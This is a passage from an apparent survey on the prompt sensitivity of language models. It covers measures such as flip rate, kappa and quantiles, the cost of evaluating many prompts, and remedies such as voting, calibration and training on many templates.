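| Ranking stability | $\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{K(K^2-1)}$ | Whether the choice of prompt changes which model looks better |

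A test should measure the spread of accuracy as well as the mean, because two models can have the same mean and very different spreads. Chatterjee and colleagues note that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two such models, although the documents published with new models often leave sensitivity out.

The spread is more informative when the tester measures it separately for each part of the prompt. Ajith and colleagues did this for the demonstrations. They compared seven options for the instruction, including handwritten instructions, automatically generated ones and no instruction, on 13 models and nine tasks. For each option, they drew 16 random sets of demonstrations and called the standard deviation of the 16 accuracies the selectional sensitivity. They calculated permutational sensitivity the same way, using 16 random orders of the demonstrations.

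These figures are rough because they come from only 16 draws. If the accuracies are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 4.6 points.

This is one of the few designs that vary the content of the demonstrations under several instructions. Ajith and colleagues report that the sensitivities did not differ much between methods, but similar sensitivities don't rule out an interaction between instructions and demonstrations. If one instruction scores 80% and 70% with two sets of demonstrations and another scores 70% and 80%, their sensitivities are identical but each works best with a different set. To find the interaction, a tester needs the individual accuracies, not just their standard deviations.

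The worst case depends on a single prompt, so a low quantile is a steadier measure. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest reporting the 5% quantile, the accuracy that only 5% of prompts fall below, as a guide to what a user with no skill in writing prompts might get. The median then represents typical performance, and the 95% quantile represents what an expert might achieve.

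In the formula for Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement, $\bar{P}$ is how often two prompts are both right or both wrong on a query, averaged over all pairs of prompts and all queries. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, $\bar{A}^2 + (1-\bar{A})^2$. Suppose two prompts are each 95% accurate and agree on 95% of queries. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.47. Half of each prompt's errors are on queries that the other gets right. If the prompts were each 50% accurate and still agreed on 95% of queries, kappa would be 0.90, because they would share nearly all of their errors. The same number of changes can give very different values of kappa, which is a reason to report the flip rate too.

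To measure ranking stability, the tester ranks $K$ models under two prompts, computes Spearman's $\rho$ from the difference $d_m$ between each model $m$'s two ranks, and averages $\rho$ over all pairs of prompts. This measure is coarse when there are few models. Among four models, swapping two neighbours lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.8, even if they were practically tied. Prompt rankings can also be unstable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt frequently changed between evaluations, especially with small budgets.

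### Why accuracy can stay level while answers change

A change in accuracy is the share of answers that become right minus the share that become wrong, so large gains and losses can cancel. Suppose changing the prompt on a 500-question multiple-choice test turns 40 right answers wrong and 38 wrong answers right, and replaces 12 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but the flip rate, the share of answers that changed, is 18%.

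Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in eight models on four benchmarks. They put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of each question. For each question they computed $\Delta_q$, the model's accuracy with the added text, averaged over ten such texts, minus its accuracy without it. They summarized the results with two measures. Instability is the average of $\lvert\Delta_q\rvert$ over all questions, and worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. The table gives some of the results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

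| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Average accuracy did not change for gpt-4.1, but it fell by nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions, which differed between models. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy on that question would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. This may explain why the effects nearly cancel. If the added text shifts borderline answers in no particular direction, it will correct about as many as it makes wrong.

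Instability must be corrected for chance, because random differences in accuracy count as change once their absolute values are taken. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question in each condition. If the chance of a right answer to a question is 50% in both conditions, the two measured accuracies will still differ by about 13 points on average. To estimate this noise, they resampled the answers given without the added text, treating some as if they had come from the other condition. They then subtracted the estimate from the measured instability. Repeated runs of the clean few-shot prompt would allow the same correction.

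Their measure can also miss changes, because it averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value. If five texts make a question easier and five make it harder, its $\Delta_q$ can be zero. For a few-shot prompt, it is better to compare each version with the clean prompt and then average the absolute differences.

Zhang and colleagues did not reword instructions or vary demonstrations, but in a further test on gpt-5.4 they replaced the pseudo-words with a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same dataset. This conversation closely resembles a set of demonstrations, and instability was higher with it than with pseudo-words, random tokens or web pages. The models in the table used no reasoning or the least they allow. When gpt-4.1 had to reason step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from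 19.7 to 6.4.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instruction, the format of the answer and the way of asking for it. The usual way to score a multiple-choice test is to count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma-2's scores on one such test, ARC-Challenge, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

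Hua and colleagues then let the model write its answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. An average of 0.92 would result if about four in ten pairs of templates swapped two neighbouring models and the rest agreed. On MATH, where the rule-based scorer already recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. Weber and colleagues also scored answers by label probabilities, so the scoring may account for part of the large effect they found for the instruction.

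The objection is strong for accuracy but much weaker for individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. They present this, along with a kappa of 0.67, as evidence of stability. But for a model that gets 30% to 50% of the questions right, that kappa means the marks differ between any two templates on about 14% to 16% of questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved, a kappa of 0.77 at 90% accuracy implies different marks on about 4% of questions. Some sensitivity in accuracy also remains under lenient scoring, as DOVE's 8-point gap between phrasings for one model shows.

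Format errors still matter when a program has to read the answer. Alkaeed scores the answer and its format separately. In one example, the model still gave the correct diagnosis after the prompt was reworded, but it used the wrong field names, so a program would have found no answer. A test of few-shot prompts should likewise report how often the answer is correct in any format and how often it is correct in the required format. The difference is the part of the loss that a more lenient parser could recover.

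Judges also introduce errors. When Messing used three models to judge responses on a safety benchmark, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Comparing a response with a known correct answer is easier than judging whether it is safe, and Hua and colleagues' two judges mostly gave similar results. But for one of the seven models, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with one judge and 2.0 with the other. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as the film reviews, a program that accepts a reasonable range of forms is probably better than a judge.

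### What the test costs

The example has 13 × 20 × 24 = 6,240 prompts. Running each on 500 queries takes 3.12 million model calls. Running a random sample of 100 prompts on the same queries takes 50,000.

A random sample of 100 prompts is enough to estimate the mean, the spread and the middle of the distribution, but not the extreme worst case. It has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1% of prompts, although it will almost certainly include some of the worst 5%. It is also poorly suited to finding interactions, because it will leave most of the 260 pairings of an instruction with a demonstration set untested. A complete grid of 5 instructions, 5 demonstration sets and 4 orders of each set also has 100 prompts, and it tests each of its 25 pairings four times, but its conclusions rest on only five instructions.

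The baselines and repeats need comparatively few calls. Running all 13 instructions without demonstrations adds 6,500 calls, and running ten of the prompts a second time adds 5,000.

Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the accuracy of every prompt without running every prompt on every query. It works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of prompt-query pairs, balanced so that every prompt and every query appears about equally often. Run only those.
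2. Fit a model in which each prompt has a quality $\theta_p$ and each query a difficulty $\beta_q$, and the probability of a right answer is $\sigma(\theta_p - \beta_q)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function.
3. Estimate each prompt's accuracy by using the real result where there is one and the predicted probability everywhere else.
4. Sort the estimated accuracies and read off the median, the 5% quantile or any other quantile.

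Step 2 produces the gain by accounting for how hard each query is. If one prompt gets 6 of its 10 queries right and another gets 8 of a different 10, the first may still be better, because its queries may have been harder. Other prompts' results on the same queries show whether they were. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 templates using only as many calls as running two templates in full, or 2% of the complete grid.

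PromptEval's model is too simple to represent a prompt that systematically helps with some queries and hurts with others, because a higher $\theta_p$ raises the chance of a correct answer on every query. PromptEval is therefore suited to estimating the distribution of accuracy but not flip rates.

A test of 6,240 prompts also needs a shortcut, because two full runs use only 1,000 calls, less than one per prompt. PromptEval allows $\theta_p$ to depend on a description of the prompt, such as which instruction and demonstrations it contains. But if the tester adds only a term for the instruction and a term for the demonstrations, the tester is assuming that the two don't interact in log-odds. To study joint effects with PromptEval, the tester has to include terms for the pairings and make enough calls to estimate them.

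Messing's more recent method concerns how to divide a budget. For a single model at one temperature, and with $R$ runs of each prompt on each query, a simplified version of the formula for the error in mean accuracy is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{query}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{query} \times \text{prompt}}}{nN} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{nNR}.$$

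A small pilot study provides estimates of the four variances. The table illustrates the formula with invented values of 0.10, 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.0175, which correspond to a mean accuracy of 80% and a true spread of 5 points between prompts. Each row uses 50,000 calls.

| Queries | Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 100 | 5.3 points |
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 points |
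| 500 | 100 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 1,250 | 40 | 1 | 1.2 points |

With only one prompt, neither repeats nor extra queries can reduce the error below 5 points, because they don't average out that prompt's effect. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times, which is useful for studying how much a model varies on identical input but a poor way to estimate its accuracy over many prompts. The second term of the formula assumes the tester draws every prompt independently. The grid of 5 instructions and 5 demonstration sets reuses each instruction, so the variance due to the instruction shrinks by a factor of 5, not 100.

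The best way to divide calls between questions and prompts depends on the benchmark. In Messing's test on MMLU, four prompt variants all scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences in prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance, so it made sense to add questions first and add prompts only when the questions ran out. With a large number of calls, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt. Using the calls to run each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as Messing's allocation.

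Other new methods determine where to put the repeats. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between tasks and repeated runs. They also measure how much runs of the same task disagree, and narrow the confidence interval when the runs mostly agree. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give more repeats to the responses whose scores vary most between judgments.

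### How much of a range is noise?

PromptSuite makes a test of this kind easier to set up because it can vary four parts of a prompt (instruction, prompt format, demonstrations and query content) alone or in random combinations. Habba, Dahan and colleagues tried it on nine tasks with two models, varying the first three parts. In the most striking case, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20% to 50%.

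That 30-point range comes from 50 questions and up to 25 variants, so much of it could be chance. If every variant had a true accuracy of 35% and each answer were an independent draw, the accuracies measured on 50 questions would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 25 variants would average about 27 points.

This calculation overstates the noise because all the variants use the same questions, and some questions are easy or hard whatever the prompt. Hua and colleagues' kappa of 0.67 on the same benchmark implies that about a third of the variance in correctness comes from flips between templates. If the same was true of GPT-4o-mini, the standard deviation would be 3.9 points and the expected range about 15. Random flips could therefore account for between half and nearly all of the 30 points. The lower estimate is based on another model and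 milder changes, so the true share may well lie in between.

Here "random" means that each variant changes some answers in no consistent direction, so the variant that did worst on these 50 questions might do well on the next 50. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini would have answered differently if asked again, because Habba and colleagues set the temperature to zero. The individual answers are still sensitive to the prompt, but the range isn't good evidence that some variants are 30 points better than others. One way to check is to rank the variants on half of the questions and see whether the ranking holds on the other half. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, as *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) notes, and using all of them would also help by halving the range expected from chance.

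The same caution applies to Habba and colleagues' comparison of modules, which changed one part at a time and again used 50 questions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy varied widely on GPQA-Diamond when the demonstrations were edited, but barely varied on other tasks. The main experiment changed both the instruction and the demonstrations, but its results are distributions of accuracy, with no estimate of how the two changes interact.

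### Testing models that are nearly always right

The strongest models of late 2026 would get almost every query in the film-review test right, so the test would show little difference between prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem by using a stricter measure of success. Its 544 prompts are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

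The fall is smaller than it may look. If each of the 16 answers from four runs of four variants had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular families. Visual perception questions account for 73% of the errors and have no counterpart in a text-only prompt. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong in testing, so the scores don't measure how often these models fail on ordinary questions.

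*Humanity's First Exam* varies the questions, not the instruction or the demonstrations, so it provides no direct evidence about few-shot prompts. But the stricter criterion carries over. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) distinguishes pass@$k$, which requires at least one of $k$ attempts to succeed, from pass$^k$, which requires all of them to. If the attempts are $N$ different prompts, the second becomes the share of queries that the model gets right under every one:

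$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q \prod_p Y_{pq}.$$

The share of queries that a model answers correctly under every prompt can be much lower than its worst-case accuracy. If each of ten prompts fails on a different 2% of the queries, the worst-case accuracy is 98%, but the model answers only 80% of the queries correctly under all ten. A report should give the number of prompts tested alongside both figures. It should also give the share of queries answered correctly in all of ten runs of a single prompt, because occasional random errors lower the share even when the prompt stays the same.

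Even this criterion can't detect failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. A prompt that makes no errors on 500 queries could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), failures were too rare to find within the available budget for some pairings of a model and a question template. Such models need to be tested on harder queries.

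## What makes a model or a prompt more robust to changes in both parts?

Remedies for prompt sensitivity can be applied when writing the prompt, training the model, or generating the answer. Several help, but most tests changed only the instruction or only the layout. None of the tests below paraphrased the instruction and reworded the examples in the same prompt, so the case for using these remedies when both change is largely extrapolation.

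### One comparison of several remedies

The broadest comparison is in *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt had two demonstrations and appeared in ten formats, which differed in capitalization, separators, spacing and the labelling of answer options. The demonstrations always changed format along with the query, but their content and order stayed fixed, as did the wording of the instruction.

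For each model, they compared the spread (the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats) with that of a plain few-shot prompt.

| Remedy | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Accuracy compared with plain few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher for all 8 |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 (and larger for another) | Much higher |

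Sensitivity-aware decoding penalizes an answer if its probability varies a lot when random tokens in the input change. It had the worst average rank for prediction quality, below the plain few-shot prompt.

How a program reads the answer also had a large effect. When Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer freely, the standard deviation of its accuracy across formats was about 16 points. It fell to 1.5 points when the program instead took the allowed option with the highest probability. Accuracy varied less with the second method for all eight models, though some of the difference reflects strict scoring of badly formatted answers. This advantage doesn't carry over to long answers. In a later test on maths problems, Seleznyov and colleagues found that the steadier way of generating an answer depended on the model.

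### Averaging and voting

An ensemble runs the same query through several prompts and combines the results. With $N$ versions of the prompt, $P_1$ to $P_N$, averaging picks the label

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid P_i).$$

This takes $N$ model calls per query, and one bad prompt can make the answer wrong. Suppose four prompts give "positive" a probability of 0.6 and a fifth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.48, so the ensemble answers "negative", although "positive" was more likely under four of the five prompts. Seleznyov and colleagues traced the lower accuracy of averaging to a weak format like this.

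A majority vote across prompts limits the influence of any one prompt, and it needs only the answers, not their probabilities. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

Voting across prompts makes answers more consistent, but not always more correct. If 70% of possible prompts give the right answer to a query, a majority vote among five random prompts is right 84% of the time. If only 40% do, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single prompt.

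Agrawal and colleagues tested voting as a defense against damaged instructions, in prompts without demonstrations. A model wrote several versions of each damaged instruction, and voting among them cut the average performance drop rate by a third. Self-denoising, in which the model repairs the instruction before using it, cut the drop rate by 42%, or by 44% when the model repeated the repair up to five times, stopping once nothing changed. Fine-tuning a model to make the repairs increased the reduction to 59%. But the fine-tuned model may have had an unfair advantage, because its training examples came partly from PromptBench, the library that also supplied the test instructions.

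Repair is unlikely to help with the edited reviews that Qiu and colleagues used as demonstrations, because those reviews were already grammatical and correctly labelled. Voting is easier to extend to joint perturbations, because each member of the ensemble can have its own instruction and demonstrations. If all the members share one instruction, the vote averages out only the effects of the demonstrations. Neither study tested an ensemble that varied both.

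### Calibration

Demonstrations can make a model favour one label whatever the query is, for example because that label came last or appeared most often. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, measures this bias with an input that has no content. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to ignore phrasing, summarizes the method. In its simplest form it has four steps:

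1. Keep the instruction, the demonstrations and the template, but replace the query with a content-free input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label.
3. For a real query, divide each label's probability by the one recorded in step 2, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

Suppose that with the sample prompt, the model gives "N/A" a 70% chance of being positive and a 30% chance of being negative, and gives a real review 60% and 40%. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, or 39% and 61% after rescaling. Correcting for the prompt's bias toward "positive" therefore changes the answer to "negative".

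With two labels, this amounts to subtracting one log-odds from another. If $s(I, D, x)$ is the log-odds of "positive", the calibrated value is

$$s(I, D, x) - s(I, D, \text{N/A}).$$

Suppose a new instruction or new demonstrations alone would raise the log-odds of every input by 0.5, but both together raise them by 2. The log-odds for "N/A" also rise by 2, so the subtraction removes the whole shift, including the interaction. In theory, calibration can therefore handle a joint change as easily as a single one if someone repeats steps 1 and 2 for each new prompt. But it can't remove a change that affects some queries more than others, and it works properly only if "N/A" is a neutral input for the model. In Weber and colleagues' crossed experiment, calibration lowered average accuracy for most models.

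Batch calibration replaces "N/A" with real queries. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability for each query. This works best when the labels are about equally common. Suppose 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, and the model's log-odds for the positive label are about 2 on positive reviews and about −2 on negative ones. The average is about 1.6, and subtracting it from a mildly positive review's log-odds of 1 gives −0.6, which changes a correct positive label to negative.

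Seleznyov and colleagues tested the methods on unbalanced data by making one class 90% of the examples in every task. They ranked the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that stays informative when classes are unequal. On the original data, batch calibration had an average rank of 2.6 (1 is best), ahead of plain few-shot prompting at 2.9. On the unbalanced data, its rank worsened to 3.2, behind few-shot prompting at 2.7. Batch calibration is a good default for balanced tasks but risky for tasks like fraud detection, where one label is rare.

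### Choosing the demonstrations

Evidence from earlier sections suggests two ways to choose demonstrations for robustness. One is to use demonstrations that rule out rival tasks, like the distinctive national sports in Tong and colleagues' test. This should make the model less dependent on the instruction. The other is to use demonstrations that resemble the expected queries, since those with the same kind of fault often help with faulty queries. Neither experiment changed the instruction. Gu and colleagues damaged the instruction but didn't compare different choices of demonstrations.

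### Training on many phrasings

Training a model on each task in many formats, which might teach it to ignore the format, has had mixed results. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, on examples with varied capitalization, separators and spacing. Accuracy rose a lot, but the spread across formats rarely fell. New combinations of familiar format elements made little difference. When the training data came from an unrelated dataset, accuracy was lower than with few-shot prompting and no fine-tuning, so the original gain must have come largely from seeing labelled examples of the right kind. Adding a consistency loss, which penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities under different formats, led to lower accuracy and a larger spread than training on the varied examples alone.

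Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, studied larger changes in wording. They trained four base models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from task types not in the training data. The table gives the average Rouge-L score over all templates and the score with the worst template. Rouge-L measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

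| Model | Untrained, four demonstrations | Trained on one template per dataset | Trained on all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.7 (worst 29.6) | 51.4 (30.8) | 55.4 (40.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 (46.9) | 63.4 (41.6) | 66.8 (48.5) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.2 (5.6) | 47.9 (21.0) | 53.1 (31.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5 (21.1) | 63.9 (51.9) | 64.2 (45.8) |

Training on all the templates instead of one raised the worst score by 7 to 10 points for three models and lowered it by 6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even after the best training, a large gap remained between the best and worst templates.

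The results with four demonstrations are the most relevant to joint perturbations, because each template reworded the text around both the query and the demonstrations, while the examples themselves stayed the same. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the best and worst templates was 45 points without demonstrations and 30 points with them. Training on all the templates left a gap of about 28 points without demonstrations. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't give demonstrations to the trained models, so it is unclear whether the benefits of training and demonstrations add up.

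#### Merging conflicting updates

Sadrieh's thesis investigates why training on many templates doesn't help more. For each template, training computes a gradient, which is the direction to adjust each weight to improve the answers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients of at least two templates pointed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

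The thesis keeps the usual training objective, which is to make the correct answer more probable, but combines the gradients differently. Its main method, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each template on the same examples.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the values to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
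4. Average only the values with that sign, and use the result to update the weight.

If three templates give one weight the values +3, +1 and −2, the ordinary average is about +0.7, while Prompt-TIES gives +2. A variant called Prompt-DARE zeroes values at random in step 2 and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Sadrieh compared both methods with eight baselines. Three trained on a single template per dataset, and three trained on several templates, arranged in batches in different ways. The last two added an objective to make either the outputs or the internal representations agree across templates. The simplest approach with several templates, which shuffled everything together, usually had the best average scores. It gained 1.4 to 4.1 Rouge-L points over the average single-template run.

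Gradient merging mainly improved consistency on individual questions. On the two small models, it roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates. It somewhat lowered average performance on the small Llama model but not on the small Qwen model. It did not give the highest scores on the worst template. Its advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

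The variance figure may overstate how much the method improves robustness, because it leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every template. If training makes the model always fail a question that it used to get right sometimes, that question drops out of the average and the model looks more robust. This happened with at least one of the six highly variable questions that Sadrieh inspected by hand.

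The thesis also shows why picking a better template has limited value. Sadrieh found that the gap between the best and worst templates for a whole dataset was on average 54% smaller than the average gap for a single question, because the best template for one question was often not the best for another. Random flips also widen the gap for single questions, so the true figure may be lower. Calibration has the same limit, since it removes only shifts that all queries share.

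Sadrieh's training and test prompts contained no examples, so the results are evidence only about changes to the instruction and the template. Applying them to few-shot prompts is an extrapolation.

### The character between demonstrations

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the separator between demonstrations, using 30 options such as "#", "!" and a line break. On MMLU, the choice of separator changed accuracy by 16 to 29 points for four open-weight models. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 33% with "?" to 79% with "@", but the range would have been 18 points without the two worst characters.

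They then added a line at the top of the prompt, saying that the examples below were "separated by" the character used. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by between 1 and 28 points. Su and colleagues describe this as a gain in robustness, but the range of accuracy across separators narrowed in only five of the nine combinations. The worst-case accuracy supports their description better, since it rose in eight combinations and was unchanged in the ninth.

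This experiment crosses a change to the instruction with a change to the layout of the demonstrations, and the two interact very strongly. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the added line raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 25% to 74% when the separator was "%", but only from 24% to 28% when it was "_". Testing the line with just one separator could have made it seem either essential or almost irrelevant, depending on the separator.

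The line may also have helped on CommonsenseQA because it introduced the multiple-choice questions and answers that followed. Su and colleagues' set-up suggests that the original prompt had no such introduction. MMLU is a fairer test because its prompts already had one. Naming the separator raised average accuracy on MMLU by about 3 points for the two Llama models and 14 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with randomly chosen separators and found no consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect this is because the training data contained no few-shot prompts. But accuracy varied by only 1 to 2 points across separators after either kind of training, so there was little left to improve. Without the same figures for the model before fine-tuning, it's unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning had already made it less sensitive to separators or whether it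 was never very sensitive to them.

### Writing and tuning the prompt

The wording of the instruction can make a prompt more robust. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways and had a model score the responses. Instructions with high and stable scores tended to use specific technical terms and to state explicitly what to do, as in "compare and contrast" instead of "tell me about". A tool that added such wording reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 41%.

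Some of that stability comes from asking for something narrower. "Format as bullet points" rules out many otherwise acceptable answers, so it can change the task as well as clarify it. Xie and colleagues also report that scores vary less for instructions with higher average scores, but scores close to the maximum have little room to vary. They tested only instructions, not demonstrations.

#### Why a tuned pair may be fragile

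*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* mainly tuned the instruction and the demonstrations in turn, while *Prompt Optimization with EASE?* searched for both together. A pair found by joint search may score highly because its instruction and demonstrations fit each other unusually well, and that fit can disappear when either one changes.

Under the analysis-of-variance formula, $A_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$, replacing the demonstrations with a random set from a large pool gives an expected accuracy of $\mu + a_i$, so the prompt loses both the demonstrations' effect $b_j$ and the interaction $c_{ij}$. Here is an invented example with an overall average of 80%.

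| Tuning | Instruction's effect | Demonstrations' effect | Interaction | Accuracy | Expected accuracy with new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | +2 | +2 | +6 | 90% | 82% |
| Separately | +3 | +3 | 0 | 86% | 83% |

The jointly tuned prompt starts 4 points ahead and ends up 1 point behind. Replacing the instruction would have the same effect. Part of the measured interaction may also be due to chance, and that part would disappear on new queries even if the prompt stayed the same.

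Rewording one half of a jointly tuned prompt changes it less than replacing that half does, so the real loss might be small. None of the studies discussed here tested either change. The closest evidence is from Voronov and colleagues, who found that the best templates can change when the demonstrations do.

An optimiser could guard against this by scoring each instruction on its average accuracy over several demonstration sets, which rewards a high $a_i$ rather than a $c_{ij}$ that happens to be high. Sadrieh's review describes a related tool, BATprompt, which perturbs the input and then has the model revise the prompt to withstand the perturbation. BATprompt targets faults in the input, not changes to the demonstrations.

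### Which remedies have faced changes to both parts?

The table shows what the tests of each remedy changed.

| Remedy | Instruction | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Voting or averaging | Damaged wording, with no demonstrations (Agrawal and colleagues) | Layout only (Seleznyov and colleagues) |
| Self-denoising | Damaged wording | None in the prompt |
| Calibration | Four templates (Weber and colleagues) | Number, labels, template and source task (Weber and colleagues); layout (Seleznyov and colleagues) |
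| Training on many templates | Reworded, with no demonstrations (Sadrieh and Štefánik) | Layout only (Seleznyov and colleagues) |
| Naming the separator | One added line (Su and colleagues) | Separator only (Su and colleagues) |
| More specific wording | Reworded (Xie and colleagues) | Not varied |
| Joint tuning | Not changed after tuning | Not changed after tuning |

Calibration and naming the separator are the only methods that have been tested in an experiment that crossed changes to the instruction with changes to the examples. Naming the separator helped on average, but how much it helped depended heavily on the separator. Calibration did badly in Weber and colleagues' experiment, which used content-free calibration on models from early 2023. It did well in Seleznyov and colleagues' experiment, which used batch calibration but never reworded the instruction.
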